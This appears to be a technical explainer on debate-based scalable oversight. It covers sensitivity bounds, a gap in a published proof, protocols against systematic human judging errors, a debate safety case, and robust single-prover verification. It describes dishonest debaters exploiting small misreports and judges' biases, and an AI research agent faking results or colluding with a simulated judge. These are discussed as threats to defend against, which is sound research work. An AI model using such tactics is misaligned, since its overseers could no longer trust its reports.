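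If every probability rises by ε, the effects add. The Margulis–Russo formula makes this exact. In the form given by *Sharp threshold phenomena in statistical physics* (2018), if every answer is yes with the same probability p, and f(p) is the probability that M outputs yes, then

f′(p) = Inf₁ + Inf₂ + … + Inf_T,

where Infᵢ is the influence of answer i. The sum is also the expected number of pivotal answers. A proof in *The Query Complexity of Certification* (2022) gives each answer its own probability pᵢ and takes the derivative with respect to one pᵢ at a time, so the same reasoning covers raters who agree on some questions and divide on others.

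In the contract example, when raters approve every clause with certainty, a single no would change the verdict, so each of the 1,000 influences is 1 and they add up to 1,000. In the evenly divided vote, one answer decides the result only if the other 1,000 split exactly in half, which happens about 2.5 percent of the time. The 1,001 influences therefore add up to about 25.

No monotone plan does worse than majority vote when raters are evenly divided on every question. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) proves this by writing the sum of influences as the expected number of voters who agree with the outcome minus the number who disagree. Majority vote always sides with the larger group, so no other rule can make this difference larger.

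For other values of p, *The pivotal set of a Boolean function* (2024) proves that the expected number of pivotal answers in a monotone plan is at most

√(T · f(p) / (p(1 − p))).

If p lies between 10 and 90 percent, this bound is at most 3.3√T. The contract's sum exceeds that figure because p(1 − p) is tiny when raters are almost unanimous. With 1,000 clauses that each win approval 99.96 percent of the time, M outputs yes with probability 0.67, the bound is about 1,300, and the actual sum is 670. A monotone plan can therefore have a slope of order T only where raters nearly all agree. These limits do not apply to the odd-or-even test, because it is not monotone.

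The formula gives the slope at one point, whereas Definition 6.1 covers every altered oracle, however different from the real one. For the vote with 90 percent agreement, the chance that any answer is pivotal is below 1 in 10²⁰⁰, so small misreports have essentially no effect. K is 2.3 only because the definition also covers an oracle under which agreement has fallen to about 50 percent.

The proof of Theorem 6.2 never uses such an oracle. It requires only that changing the probabilities by less than 1/d moves the result by at most 1/150. Setting d = 150K ensures this but can make d much larger than necessary. In the vote with 90 percent agreement, all the probabilities could fall by 1/3, from 0.9 to about 0.57, and the chance of a wrong majority would still be only about 1 in 100,000. The proof therefore works with d = 3. This reduces the verifier's sample, 192d² log 100, from 124 million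 answers at K = 2.5 to about 8,000. The sample doesn't grow with the number of questions, so with 90 percent agreement debate starts to save human effort at about 8,000 questions.

### Why a reliable judge needs only one question

If the judge's answers never vary, one question to the judge settles the same contract, because A can defend a false claim only by writing "yes" next to a clause where the judge will certainly say "no".

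Because raters' answers are random, A can spread a lie over the whole contract. Suppose raters approve each clause with probability 99.8 percent. M then outputs yes about 13.5 percent of the time, so the correct answer is no. If A reports 99.99 percent for every clause and B does not challenge the reports, the debate ends in a yes about 90 percent of the time. Each report is wrong by only 0.19 percentage points. A single rater asked about any one clause would almost always say yes, and A's report would look correct.

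Catching this lie takes thousands of answers. The first no takes 500 answers on average. In 3,000 answers, there would be six noes on average if the true figure is 99.8 percent and 0.3 if A's report is right. If the verifier rejects A's report whenever there are two or more noes, it will be wrong less than 4 percent of the time in either case.

So in this example a suitable test needs about 3T answers. The figure of 20 trillion in Theorem 6.2 comes from a sampling bound that ignores how little the answers vary when raters are nearly unanimous. A test designed for such raters could reduce the number of answers from order T² to order T, but the full run also needs T answers, so debate would still not reduce the number of answers needed.

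Whether one question is enough or thousands are needed depends on the judge's error rate multiplied by T, the number of questions in a run. If every question has a clear right answer and raters miss it once in a million times, at most one in a thousand runs of 1,000 questions goes wrong. Any false verdict then requires at least one badly wrong entry, which one question will almost always expose. Once the error rate reaches about 1/T, errors are likely to matter in a single run, and A can imitate them with small misreports. Keeping the error rate of each step far below 1/T should therefore recover most of the benefit of a reliable judge.

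### Repetition inside the base computation

One way to do this is to change M so that it asks each question several times and uses the majority answer. Repeating the whole debate cannot replace this step, because the same small misreports can succeed in every repetition.

Suppose raters favour one answer on every question by a *margin* γ, so that the favoured answer has probability at least 1/2 + γ. By Hoeffding's inequality, the majority of m independent answers is wrong with probability at most exp(−2mγ²). If M has T questions, the chance that any of the T majorities is wrong is at most T times this. Choosing m of order (log T)/γ² is enough to keep that chance small, even if every probability moves by γ/2 towards the wrong answer. Larger shifts may overturn the result, but they can change it by at most 1, so K is of order 1/γ, whatever T is.

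Suppose that there are 1,000 questions, that 80 percent of raters favour the right answer to each, and that M asks each question 500 times. The margin is 0.3. If misreports reduce it by ε, the chance that any majority is wrong is at most

1,000 · exp(−1,000 · (0.3 − ε)²).

This bound reaches 1 at ε ≈ 0.217, when the probabilities have fallen from 80 to about 58 percent. K is therefore at most about 1/0.217, or 4.6. With a million questions and the same 500 repeats, K is at most 5.5. The calculation uses only the chance that some majority is wrong, so it applies however M combines the majorities. It covers both the contract and the odd-or-even test, each of which had a K of 1,000 without repeats.

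The new M uses 500,000 questions instead of 1,000, but it works better. The original M uses only one rater per clause, so if 80 percent of raters would approve each clause, it would almost never accept even a good contract. The new M accepts whenever a clear majority of raters would approve each clause.

Theorem 6.2 still requires many human answers. At K = 4.6, the published formula gives a sample of about 420 million answers, far more than the 500,000 in the full repeated run. Choosing d directly, as in the vote example, reduces the sample to about 32,000.

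If every question has such a margin, though, the protocol for a reliable judge needs far fewer human answers. A writes the majority's answer to each question instead of a probability. B points to one entry, and the verifier asks 23 raters and takes their majority. With 80 percent agreement, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a wrong majority to less than 2 percent. The correct side therefore wins at least 98 percent of debates with at most 23 human answers, and this number does not grow with T. The debaters' task is also easier, because they only need to know which answer most raters favour, not the exact share.

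The stochastic protocol is useful where this shortcut fails, in plans that include some evenly divided questions but do not depend much on any one of them. A literature review may include a hundred studies on which raters split evenly and still reach the same conclusion however those studies are judged. Repetition cannot settle such questions, and it can even make a result more sensitive to small errors. If M's output depends on one evenly divided question, asking it 500 times raises the slope from 1 to about 18.

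The margin therefore has to hold on every question a debater can raise. When the plan is fixed in advance, these are the questions M sends to the oracle in a correct run on any possible input. This is harder to guarantee if A supplies the plan and its justification, as in Theorem 7.2, because a dishonest debater could word the plan's steps so that raters are evenly divided on them. A researcher would have to rule out borderline questions in every plan A could write, and the protocol does not check for them.

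Repetition also assumes that the answers are independent. If M asks the same person 500 times and that person has a settled opinion, the majority is no more reliable than the first answer. The 2025 prover-estimator protocol also relies on a majority vote over independent pieces of evidence, and *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* points out that the protocol's own designers say calls to the oracle cannot verify this independence.

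### The same question in different rounds

When the same question comes up more than once, A may report a different probability each time, which brings back the gap in the written proof of Theorem 6.2.

The repair by repetition still works if A varies its reports, because Hoeffding's inequality does not require the 500 answers to share one probability, as long as each favours the right answer by the stated margin. More generally, if M is monotone and its list of questions is fixed, A gains nothing by varying its reports. Its most effective strategy within a given tolerance is to shift every report in the same direction, which the definition already covers.

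The danger comes from plans in which a yes helps in one round and hurts in another, as in the earlier example with four million repeats. The lie can be even smaller. Suppose M asks one evenly divided question 10 million times and outputs yes if the first half of the answers contains at least 791 more yeses than the second half. In a faithful run this happens 31 percent of the time, so the correct answer is no, and K under Definition 6.1 is about 0.6.

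A dishonest debater A reports 50.08 percent throughout the first half and 49.92 percent throughout the second. If B doesn't challenge these reports, A loses only about three times in a million. B cannot prevent this by challenging smaller discrepancies, because each report is off by 0.08 percentage points, and the proof allows an honest debater's own estimate to be off by 0.083 points.

The influences explain why the problem can't be seen from K. Each of the 10 million answers is pivotal with probability of about 0.00022, so the influences add up to roughly 2,200. An extra yes in the first half pushes the result towards yes, and one in the second half pushes it towards no. These two effects cancel when the question has a single probability, but they add together when A's reports change.

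The error in the written proof is in how Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct the altered oracle. They work backwards from the last round, and at each round they take the oracle built for the later rounds and replace the probability of the current question with A's report. They then treat the later rounds as unchanged. This is correct unless the question comes up again, in which case the replacement overwrites its later probability too. In the example, the finished oracle has a probability of 50.08 percent in every round. M would output yes about 31 percent of the time with that oracle, but A wins the actual debate almost every time.

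The fix is to require the Lipschitz bound to hold even when the answer probabilities vary with the round and the bits drawn so far, as the Lean version in effect does. In the example, K then rises from 0.6 to about 2,450, and the published sample size rises to about 120 trillion answers. These large values are a reasonable warning, because the result depends on differences too small to check without a very large number of answers.

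Mechanical steps need a separate correction. In the published protocol, B applies the same tolerance to A's reports on these steps as on the others, a third of a percentage point at K = 1. Suppose that M copies a marker unchanged through 1,000 mechanical steps. The marker starts at 0 and its final value is the verdict, so the correct verdict is always no. While the marker is 0, A reports a 0.3 percent chance that the next value is 1, and B does not object because the error is within the tolerance. The marker changes to 1 at some point with a probability of about 95 percent, and A then copies it correctly to the end and wins.

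Definition 6.1 does not protect against this, because it limits only the effect of changes in the oracle, which these steps do not use. The protocol code that Irving posted has no separate category for mechanical steps. Every round is a probability report, so K has to cover all of them. K then accounts for errors in the mechanical steps, but it is 1,000 for this plan even though the plan includes no questions for a human.

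Another correction, which uses no human answers, is to require exact reports of 0 or 1 for mechanical steps. B challenges any other value, and the verifier redoes the step and accepts only the exact answer. K then has to cover only the judge's answers.

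## A judge who is consistently wrong on some questions

Theorem 6.2 defines correctness by the judge's own probabilities, so it doesn't protect against a mistake that most people share. Brown-Cohen and colleagues end their paper by asking whether debate can still work if the oracle "gives incorrect answers on some subset of queries." They suggest two versions. In one, the errors may fall on any subset of limited size. In the other, the subset is random, but the wrong answers may be anything.

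Randomly placed errors are much easier to handle. Suppose raters misjudge a random tenth of all questions, and every rewording counts as a new question. M can then ask about each study in five wordings and take the majority answer, which is wrong less than 1 percent of the time. Rewording doesn't help if the raters have misunderstood the study itself, because all five answers will be wrong. Such shared misunderstandings are the main difficulty, and the version with an arbitrary subset covers them.

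Asking more people does not help either. Suppose a third of the students given caffeine in a trial dropped out because they slept badly. This biases the comparison, but 70 percent of raters overlook it and call the trial sound. The majority of a panel of 101 raters would then be right in only about one panel in 77,000. If debates turn on this trial, the debater who calls it sound keeps winning, and training teaches the debaters to repeat the raters' mistake.

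### Errors in unknown places

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposed a way to protect a debate against such errors without knowing which questions they affect. The proposal models human judgement as a map H : X → ΔY, which takes each question in X to a probability distribution over the possible answers Y. As with the stochastic oracle, people may disagree at random, but here H can also be wrong, which requires a standard of truth outside the judge.

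Ideally, the base computation M would be safe despite the errors H makes when consulted. M would have to ask enough people to average out the noise, and find other questions to ask wherever people are reliably wrong. Irving considers this too much to expect. A more realistic starting point is a computation N that would be safe if people made no errors, or perhaps only random ones. The protocol then has to handle the errors that N can't, given some assumption that limits them. Irving suggests assuming that H is wrong on at most a share ε of questions drawn from a probability distribution μ, without requiring anyone to know which questions H gets wrong.

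The protocol adds one rule to a debate in which A defends a claim and B attacks it. B chooses a *classifier* R, a function that labels every possible question 0 or 1. Whenever the debate puts a question labelled 1 to the judge, B may replace the judge's answer with any other. The questions labelled 1 must have total probability at most ε under μ.

This protects against false claims because an honest B can mark exactly the questions the judge gets wrong and restore the right answers. The debate then runs as if the judge made no errors, and A loses. But a dishonest B can use the same power to falsify correct answers. With unlimited computing power on both sides, A therefore wins only if there is an argument for the claim that survives errors on any share ε of the questions. B's falsifications add to the judge's own mistakes, so in the worst case a true claim has to survive wrong answers on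 a share 2ε of all questions.

A contract that needs a yes on all of its 1,000 clauses fails this test, because B only has to overwrite one answer. A literature review in which nine out of ten studies agree has a better chance of passing. Under the rule, A can also lose while defending a true claim, so a loss does not show that the claim is false. If A loses when defending the claim and also when defending its opposite, the sensible conclusion is that the debate has not settled the question.

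### A saved copy of the debater as the classifier

B cannot write the classifier down. For questions 300 bits long, the full list of marks would have 2³⁰⁰ entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Irving's solution adapts cross-examination and uses a saved copy of B, named Cliff, in place of the list:

1. The debate starts with a question x.
2. The verifier saves a copy of B. It can ask this copy, Cliff, whether to reject any given question y, and it restores Cliff to the saved state after every answer.
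3. The verifier draws questions from μ and checks that Cliff does not reject too many of them.
4. A and B hold the debate. If Cliff rejects a question meant for the judge, B sets the answer.

Because Cliff has no memory of earlier questions, it cannot reject rarely during the check in step 3 and then more often in the debate. The check needs only a few thousand sampled questions to distinguish a rejection rate of 1 percent from one of 2 percent. These questions go to Cliff, so the check uses no human answers.

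A knows which questions Cliff will reject and can choose an argument that avoids them. Suppose there are five separate lines of evidence for a claim, and the questions behind each line together have a probability of 0.3 percent under μ. If ε is 1 percent, Cliff can reject every question behind three of the lines but not behind four, so A can argue from one of the others. If A had to commit to one line before B chose the classifier, B could always block it.

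The version is unfinished because Cliff needs a policy before the first argument for every question the debate could reach, and the number of possible questions is enormous. It would be easier to build the policy step by step as the debate narrows, giving each branch its own share of the allowance ε. But different branches can lead to the same question. If two branches both rely on the caffeine trial with the high dropout rate, Cliff has to treat it the same way in both, and the rejection should count only once. Irving did not know how to divide the allowance among overlapping branches.

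A debater with limited computing power can mark only sets of questions that it can describe efficiently. This restricts a dishonest B, but it also prevents an honest B from correcting human errors unless they follow a pattern it can recognise. Irving's tentative intuition was that theorists could still prove something meaningful in this setting.

### Everyday questions and the questions debaters choose

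The rule also does not specify which distribution μ should be. Irving considers a natural distribution, such as the questions people normally receive, and the distribution that the debaters induce, meaning the questions that reach the judge once the debaters have been trained to play well. The two may be very different, because debaters could concentrate on strange questions that almost never come up in everyday life and that people usually get wrong. Good human judgement on everyday questions therefore does not make a debate safe.

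Suppose the judge's error rate is ε on questions as they come up in everyday life. If no question comes up in debates more than r times as often as it does in everyday life, the judge's error rate in debates is at most rε. A low ε therefore gives less protection as r grows. If ε is 1 percent, the bound allows an error rate of 50 percent at r = 50, and at r = 100 it allows the judge to be wrong every time.

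Suppose there are 100,000 everyday questions, all equally common, and raters are reliably wrong about 1,000 of them. Raters would get about four wrong in a plan that used 400 of these questions chosen at random. But suppose trained debaters bring the judge 400 questions, including 200 of the 1,000 that raters get wrong. M outputs yes if more than half of the 400 answers are yes. The correct answer is yes to only 150 of the questions, so A's claim is false. Raters say yes to those 150 and also to the 200 they misjudge, for a total of 350, so M outputs yes when it uses their answers.

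Another claim is true and also rests on 400 questions. Raters correctly answer yes to all of them. In both cases, the outcome depends on the distribution used to measure B's 1 percent allowance.

| Distribution used for the allowance | Answers B may overwrite | False claim | True claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100,000 everyday questions | 1,000 | A loses: B corrects all 200 errors, leaving 150 yeses | A can lose: a dishonest B turns all 400 answers into noes |
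| The 400 questions in the debate | 4 | A wins: at least 346 yeses remain | A wins: at least 396 yeses remain |

With the everyday distribution, false claims lose, but so do most true ones, because even a unanimous argument would need more than 2,000 questions to keep its majority after B overwrote 1,000 of them. With the debate's own distribution, true claims win, but the assumption about the judge no longer holds, because raters are wrong about half of the questions in the first debate. Raising ε to 50 percent to cover those errors would let B overturn any majority.

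Irving points out that developers can always find out the induced distribution by watching the trained debaters, but may not know the natural one. The limit on human error is still an assumption for either distribution.

In a comment on the post, Wei Dai, who writes on AI alignment, offered an analogy with a pessimistic conclusion, but doubted how relevant it was. The analogy replaces the human judge with a halting oracle, a black box that correctly reports whether any given computer program will eventually stop. The debate is about whether one particular program stops, and μ gives every program the same probability. There are about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits. Even if a billion of them are relevant to the one being debated, they make up only 10⁻²¹ of the total, so B can overwrite the oracle's answers about all of them. A has little chance unless A can prove the result without the oracle. The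 true claim in the first row of the table fails for the same reason.

Dai also asked whether B picks the classifier after seeing the question under debate, as B does in the version with Cliff. Making B choose beforehand would prevent a dishonest B from tailoring the classifier to one claim, and an honest B could in principle still mark the judge's errors, which do not depend on the claim. But B would then have to find the errors on every topic in advance, which is even more than the unfinished protocol requires of Cliff. The analogy is probably too pessimistic for conclusions that people can reach from many unrelated kinds of evidence, but the problem it describes is serious for claims that rest on a few specialised questions.

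### Choosing the error limit

Irving wants assumptions about people that researchers can verify by experiment. Dai's other objection is that they can't measure ε for many of the questions that matter, because they have no source of true answers to compare with the human ones.

Irving gave two replies. Developers can sometimes get more accurate answers by using more resources, such as a team of experts with plenty of time. If they also know μ, which is hard to know, they can estimate how often ordinary judges go wrong. Alternatively, they can raise ε until the AI system stops making progress on a useful task, such as safety research, and then lower it slightly. Irving admitted that this option "isn't amazing" but expected developers to choose many safety settings this way.

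Comparison with experts can reveal only mistakes the experts do not share. If a careful team overturns eight of 1,000 ordinary judgements, that suggests an error rate of 0.8 percent. But if the team also overlooks the dropouts in the caffeine trial, that mistake does not appear in the figure. Setting ε by usefulness has no connection to the true error rate. If people are wrong on 3 percent of questions and useful work stops at ε = 2 percent, developers would run the protocol without its guarantee.

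Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, argued that any single error rate is too simple. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or stressed, and their error rate also depends on their skills and the task. Some of these conditions produce mostly random errors, whereas manipulation such as flattery can push people towards a particular wrong answer. One could treat the conditions as part of the question, but μ would then have to describe how often judges are tired or face flattery, and the debaters control the flattery.

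### Human error in a debate safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body. The hypothetical system is an AI agent that does AI research inside a company. The main danger is that it sabotages the research, for instance by faking results. Developers train it through debate to be honest.

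The sketch assumes that random errors by the judges "should wash out over the course of training," so the concern is systematic error. Because a simulated judge stands in for people, developers have to defend two claims. The first is that the systematic error in the human judgements, compared with reality, stays within some limit. The second is that the simulation stays close to those judgements, which could be false if, for example, the simulated judge deliberately misrepresented them, perhaps in collusion with the system in training.

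Buhl and colleagues suggest trial debates as evidence for the first claim. In a field such as mathematics, researchers can compare the judges' answers with the truth, but the results may not carry over to fields where nobody can check the answers. There, researchers can at least test for known biases, although unknown ones may remain. It is also unclear how low the systematic error has to be. Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case.

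The safety case reduces the problem by limiting what the agent does. The agent answers conceptual and empirical questions about AI research, not questions of value, so moral and emotional biases should matter less, though reasoning errors remain. The setting is also meant to be one where a small number of bad actions could not cause a disaster. The safety case can then hold when a small share of outputs are wrong, even if each wrong output does as much damage as possible.

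One proposed safeguard works much better against independent errors than against errors that all the judges share. Before anyone uses a research paper from the agent, a checking model debates it n times, and the paper passes only if it wins every time. If a flaw has an independent one in ten chance of being missed in each debate, it will be missed in all five of five debates only once in 100,000 times. But if the flaw exploits a blind spot that all the judges share, the paper passes all five.

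Buhl and colleagues suggest research on protocols that let debaters block questions people are likely to get wrong. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems, includes the same idea and refers to Irving's proposal. The list also warns that human biases are highly correlated across time and judges.

UK AISI's psychological research agenda, *Cognitive Science*, proposes experiments on reducing the errors themselves. Researchers could pool the answers of several raters, weight them by confidence, let raters discuss a question first or give them more time. Pooling alone would make the verdict on the caffeine trial more likely to be wrong, because only 30 percent of raters notice the dropouts. Weighting by confidence would correct the verdict only if those raters were confident enough for their answers to get, on average, more than 2.3 times the weight of the others'.

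### Mistakes that survive review

The assumption that ε is small is least convincing for questions with no clear test of success. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that alignment research is full of such questions and that human judgement is systematically flawed on many of them. One such question is how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about a more advanced system. They worry that AI agents doing this research could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment without intending to deceive.

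One reason is that training on human approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Suppose an untrained agent makes 100 kinds of mistake, all equally often, and reviewers catch 90 of those kinds. If training eliminates those 90, the reviewers' miss rate rises from 10 to 100 percent, even though their judgement is as good as before. Training has shifted the questions towards the judges' weak points, as in the toy case, although no debater set out to exploit them.

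Another reason is that errors may share a cause. Suppose ten papers each have a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 1 in 10 billion. If all ten depend on one assumption that has a 5 percent chance of being false, that chance is at least 5 percent. Bowkis and colleagues expect correlated errors because AI agents share training data and model weights, human reviewers share biases, and research projects share methods.

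They doubt that current debate protocols can solve this. Breaking a hard question into smaller ones helps if those are easier to judge, but experts will still disagree on some of them, and existing protocols assume that one person can judge each one correctly. The protocols also lack a satisfactory way to recombine uncertain answers whose errors are correlated. Irving's rule would solve part of this problem because it allows the judge's errors to fall on any set of questions, even closely related ones. It gives no protection if a single misconception makes the judge wrong on more than a fraction ε of questions.

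*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* uses partly historical evidence to show that experts can be wrong together, but does not measure how often reviewers err. For example, nineteenth-century physicists believed that an invisible medium carried light, until experiments eventually corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that errors in alignment research may not be corrected in time, because developers could deploy a dangerous system before anyone discovers them.

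### Later protocols

Several works from 2026 address parts of the problem. Chen and colleagues study computations whose output survives a small share of wrong oracle answers, using one AI system instead of two debaters. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, B may object that A's argument depends too heavily on individual subclaims, but the judge is still a fixed oracle. A forum proposal, *Can we trust the judge*, adds a third AI agent that flags subclaims likely to exploit human biases. Such arguments can be effective. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), judges who explained their verdicts sided with the debater using a biased argument in 62 percent of 196 trials.

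*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) doesn't require a choice of μ, but it needs a stronger assumption. In its setting, a person questions a single AI system. The guarantees depend on limits, in each round, on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. The error bound has to hold after every possible course of the conversation, because the AI system's answers can affect which questions come next. This is much harder to justify than a limit on average error. In the toy case, raters are wrong on only 1 percent of everyday questions, but the AI system could steer the conversation to questions on which they are always wrong.

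None of these works lets a debater overwrite a limited share of the judge's answers, so Irving's protocol still has no version that works for debaters with realistic computing power.

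## Single-prover proofs for computations that survive corrupted answers

Irving's rule for overwriting some of the judge's answers works only if an honest debater uses it, and earlier debate protocols also need an honest debater. Chen and colleagues say this requires two AI systems that have the same abilities and the right incentives to debate, and that one of the systems must be truthful. They worry most about truthfulness, because it depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

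Chen and colleagues replace the debaters with a single AI system, the prover, which nobody has to trust. Barbara and colleagues had shown that no single-prover protocol can check every computation that consults an oracle while asking the oracle only a few questions. Chen and colleagues therefore restrict their protocol to *robust* computations, whose output stays the same when a small share of the oracle's answers is wrong.

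### What counts as a corrupted answer

Suppose the base computation M asks the judge N questions. M is *ε-robust* if its output never changes when an adversary replaces at most εN of the answers. The adversary may choose to replace the answers where a change does the most damage, and may turn a clear yes into a no. The Lipschitz condition instead covers slight shifts in the probabilities of all the answers.

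If M fixes its questions in advance, they are *non-adaptive*, and the number of corrupted answers is the number of places where the answers M receives differ from the judge's real answers. Counting is harder for *adaptive* questions, which depend on earlier answers. Suppose M asks whether a caffeine study is randomised. If the answer is yes, M next asks about dropouts; if no, it asks how the researchers chose the participants. If the adversary changes a yes to a no, M asks about the participants instead of dropouts. Only the changed answer counts as corrupted, provided the adversary leaves the judge's answer to the new question unchanged.

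Chen and colleagues require robustness on every possible input, whereas Guan and colleagues require it only on the input being examined. Goldwasser and Kalai (2026) weaken the condition further in *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*. They require that when the correct output is no, any run that outputs yes contains at least a fraction ε of wrong answers, and they require nothing when the correct output is yes.

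### Commit first, check afterwards

The simplest of the protocols works as follows when the prover claims that M outputs yes:

1. The prover runs M and lists all N questions with the judge's answers.
2. It sends the verifier a short fingerprint of the list, computed with a hash tree. The prover can later reveal any single entry and show that it belongs to the fingerprint, but it can no longer change an entry.
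3. Using a standard cryptographic protocol due to Kilian, the prover shows that it knows a list with this fingerprint, and that M asks exactly these questions and outputs yes if it receives these answers. This step takes the answers as given, so it does not involve the judge.
4. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random and the prover reveals them. The verifier puts each of these questions to the judge and rejects the claim if any answer differs from the list.

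If the claim is false, robustness guarantees that more than εN entries are wrong. The protocol makes 2/ε checks, so the chance that they all miss the wrong entries is at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is below e⁻², or about 14 percent. With ε = 0.1, the protocol makes 20 checks, and 44 would bring the chance below 1 percent. For a given ε, the number of checks needed does not depend on the number of questions.

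In a debate, an honest B searches for the one bad entry, but here the verifier relies on bad entries being common enough for a random sample to hit one. The prover must therefore commit to its list before it learns which entries the verifier will check. Goldwasser and Kalai remove the back-and-forth by hiding the choice of entries in a secret key. They also prove that a deterministic verifier with no secrets and only short public parameters cannot succeed if its number of questions grows more slowly than N, even if M only takes a majority vote.

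### A wide vote and a chain

Suppose M queries the judge on whether each of 1,001 studies is sound and outputs the majority answer. The judge would say yes to 900 of them. To make the output a false "no", a prover has to change at least 400 answers, so M tolerates 399 corrupted answers and ε is about 0.4. Ten random checks would all miss the changed answers about 0.6 percent of the time.

The verifier has to know in advance that the vote is not close. If the judge would say yes to only 490 studies, the correct output is no, but 11 lies are enough for a false yes. Ten checks miss all 11 about 90 percent of the time, and the verifier cannot tell that the margin was thin. One remedy is to accept a yes only if the prover's list contains at least 701 yeses. Any false claim then needs at least 201 lies, and 20 checks miss them all only about 1 percent of the time. However, the verifier can no longer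 confirm a true majority of 600.

Guan and colleagues tested a vote of this kind with their own protocol, which also relies on random checks. Their oracle was an image classifier that guesses a handwritten digit from six visible pixels, and M took a majority vote over many random six-pixel views of one image. On typical images in the test, about four in five views gave the right digit, so ε was between 0.30 and 0.32. To keep the chance of accepting a false result below one in a trillion, the verifier needed a median of 74 to 80 oracle answers, whether M used 256 views or 67 million. The team had selected 50 images on which the vote was fairly clear, so the test does not show how often real tasks are robust.

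They also concede that a plain vote needs no prover, because the verifier could itself sample about as many views and estimate the majority. A prover becomes useful when M processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions.

The contract with 1,000 clauses, in which M outputs yes only if the judge approves every clause, is not robust. If the judge would reject only one clause, a single lie changes the output. Twenty random checks find that lie 2 percent of the time, and the verifier would have to check 990 clauses to find it 99 percent of the time. In a debate with a reliable judge, B points to the bad clause and the judge has to answer only one question. The single prover is least useful for contracts like this one, with very few bad clauses. If the judge would reject 300 clauses, a false yes takes 300 lies, and ten random checks find at least one of them about 97 percent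 of the time.

The proof that no general protocol exists uses a chain of this type. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) describes it as a table of random zeros and ones in which the prover claims to know a row of all zeros, so a single 1 in the row makes the claim false.

Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, for example by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority. This helps little with the contract. If M queries each clause 500 times, a prover has to falsify about 250 answers to change the verdict on one clause. But M then makes 500,000 queries, so the prover has to corrupt only 1 in 2,000 answers, and this share stays the same however often M repeats the questions. At that ε the protocol makes about 4,000 checks, four times the number of questions in the original plan. Repetition lowered the contract's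 Lipschitz constant from 1,000 to about 5 because it averages out small shifts in every answer, but it does not help against a prover that concentrates its false answers on one clause. Chen and colleagues leave open how to turn redundancy into a general theory.

### Proofs, arguments and their costs

The protocol with the fingerprint is an *argument*, meaning it is secure only against provers with realistic computing power, whereas a *proof* is secure even against provers with unlimited computing power. A prover that could break the hash function could change its list after seeing the checks. The distinction matters if the prover may be better at cryptanalysis than the people who chose the hash function. Guan and colleagues question whether oversight should rest on cryptographic assumptions that are under increasing scrutiny from AI. They cite AI-discovered results directed against the Exponential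 Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about the difficulty of a logic problem, and a faster attack on elliptic-curve cryptography that depends on those results. Neither is an attack on hash functions, which the fingerprint protocol relies on.

Chen and colleagues also construct proofs. For non-adaptive questions, they use an *interactive proof of proximity*, in which the verifier reads a few entries of a long list and rejects if the list is far from every acceptable one. Here the verifier needs entries from the true list of M's questions and the judge's answers. It does not have this list, so it asks the prover for the entries and checks them in two ways. It puts each question to the judge, and it has the prover show, by an ordinary interactive proof, that the question is M's at that point in the list. The ordinary proof works because non-adaptive questions depend only on the input,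 not on the oracle. A prover that passes both checks has supplied true entries. If the claim is false, robustness ensures that the true list is far from every list that leads to a yes, so the verifier rejects.

With adaptive questions, the verifier cannot confirm a question without knowing the earlier answers that led to it. The protocol therefore sorts the questions into d levels, each depending only on the levels before it, and works backwards from the output. At each level, a new proof of proximity confirms the questions that came up at the level above, until the remaining questions depend only on the input. A dishonest prover could still use slightly different versions of the early answers at successive stages. The protocol prevents this by requiring the prover to send a checksum of every level at the start. At most one list of answers close to the right one can match each checksum.

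The table leaves out constant and logarithmic factors, the length of the questions and the overhead of extra security. The input has length n, and D is the depth of M, which is the length of its longest chain of steps that each depend on the one before.

| Protocol | Secure against | Questions to the judge | Verifier's time | Prover's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof, non-adaptive questions | Any prover | 1/ε | εND + 1/ε + n | Polynomial in the size of M |
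| Proof, d levels of questions | Any prover | d/ε | d(εND + 1/ε + n) | Polynomial |
| Argument with a fingerprint | Efficient provers | 1/ε | 1/ε + n | Polynomial |
| Rewinding (Guan and colleagues) | Any prover the verifier can rewind | 1/ε | 1/ε + n, after reading M once | Linear |

For a fixed ε, both proofs by Chen and colleagues reduce the number of human answers needed, but the verifier's running time still grows in proportion to N. If every question depends on the one before, d equals N and the adaptive proof no longer reduces the number of human answers. Rewinding avoids both problems without cryptography. For the largest votes in the digit experiment, the prover took about 60 times as long as running M directly. Those runs used a lookup table for the classifier's answers, so the overhead would be smaller with a slower oracle.

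### How much error by the judge is allowed

In all these protocols the oracle is deterministic. Chen and colleagues define it as a function that returns 0 or 1, and Guan and colleagues state that it is fixed. Chen and colleagues justify robustness by human fallibility, arguing that a result is not very meaningful if a few mistaken answers can overturn it. But their proofs use robustness only to let the verifier skip most checks. When the verifier does check an entry, it rejects the claim after a single mismatch.

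This strictness is a problem for an honest prover that has to predict the judge. If its predictions are wrong on 5 percent of the 1,001 studies, M still reaches the right result, but a verifier that makes ten checks rejects the prover about 40 percent of the time. The argument with the fingerprint could allow some mismatches. In the vote with ε = 0.4, the verifier could make 40 checks and reject only if more than eight fail. It would then reject this honest prover, or accept a false claim, less than 1 percent of the time.

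Robustness can also protect against the judge's own mistakes, but those mistakes count toward the number of wrong answers that M can tolerate. Suppose that 900 of the 1,001 studies are sound and the judge wrongly rejects 100 of them. At least 400 entries must still be wrong for M to output a false no. The judge would confirm up to 100 of these, which leaves at least 300 for the checks to find. If the judge wrongly rejects 400 sound studies, M outputs no even if the prover never lies.

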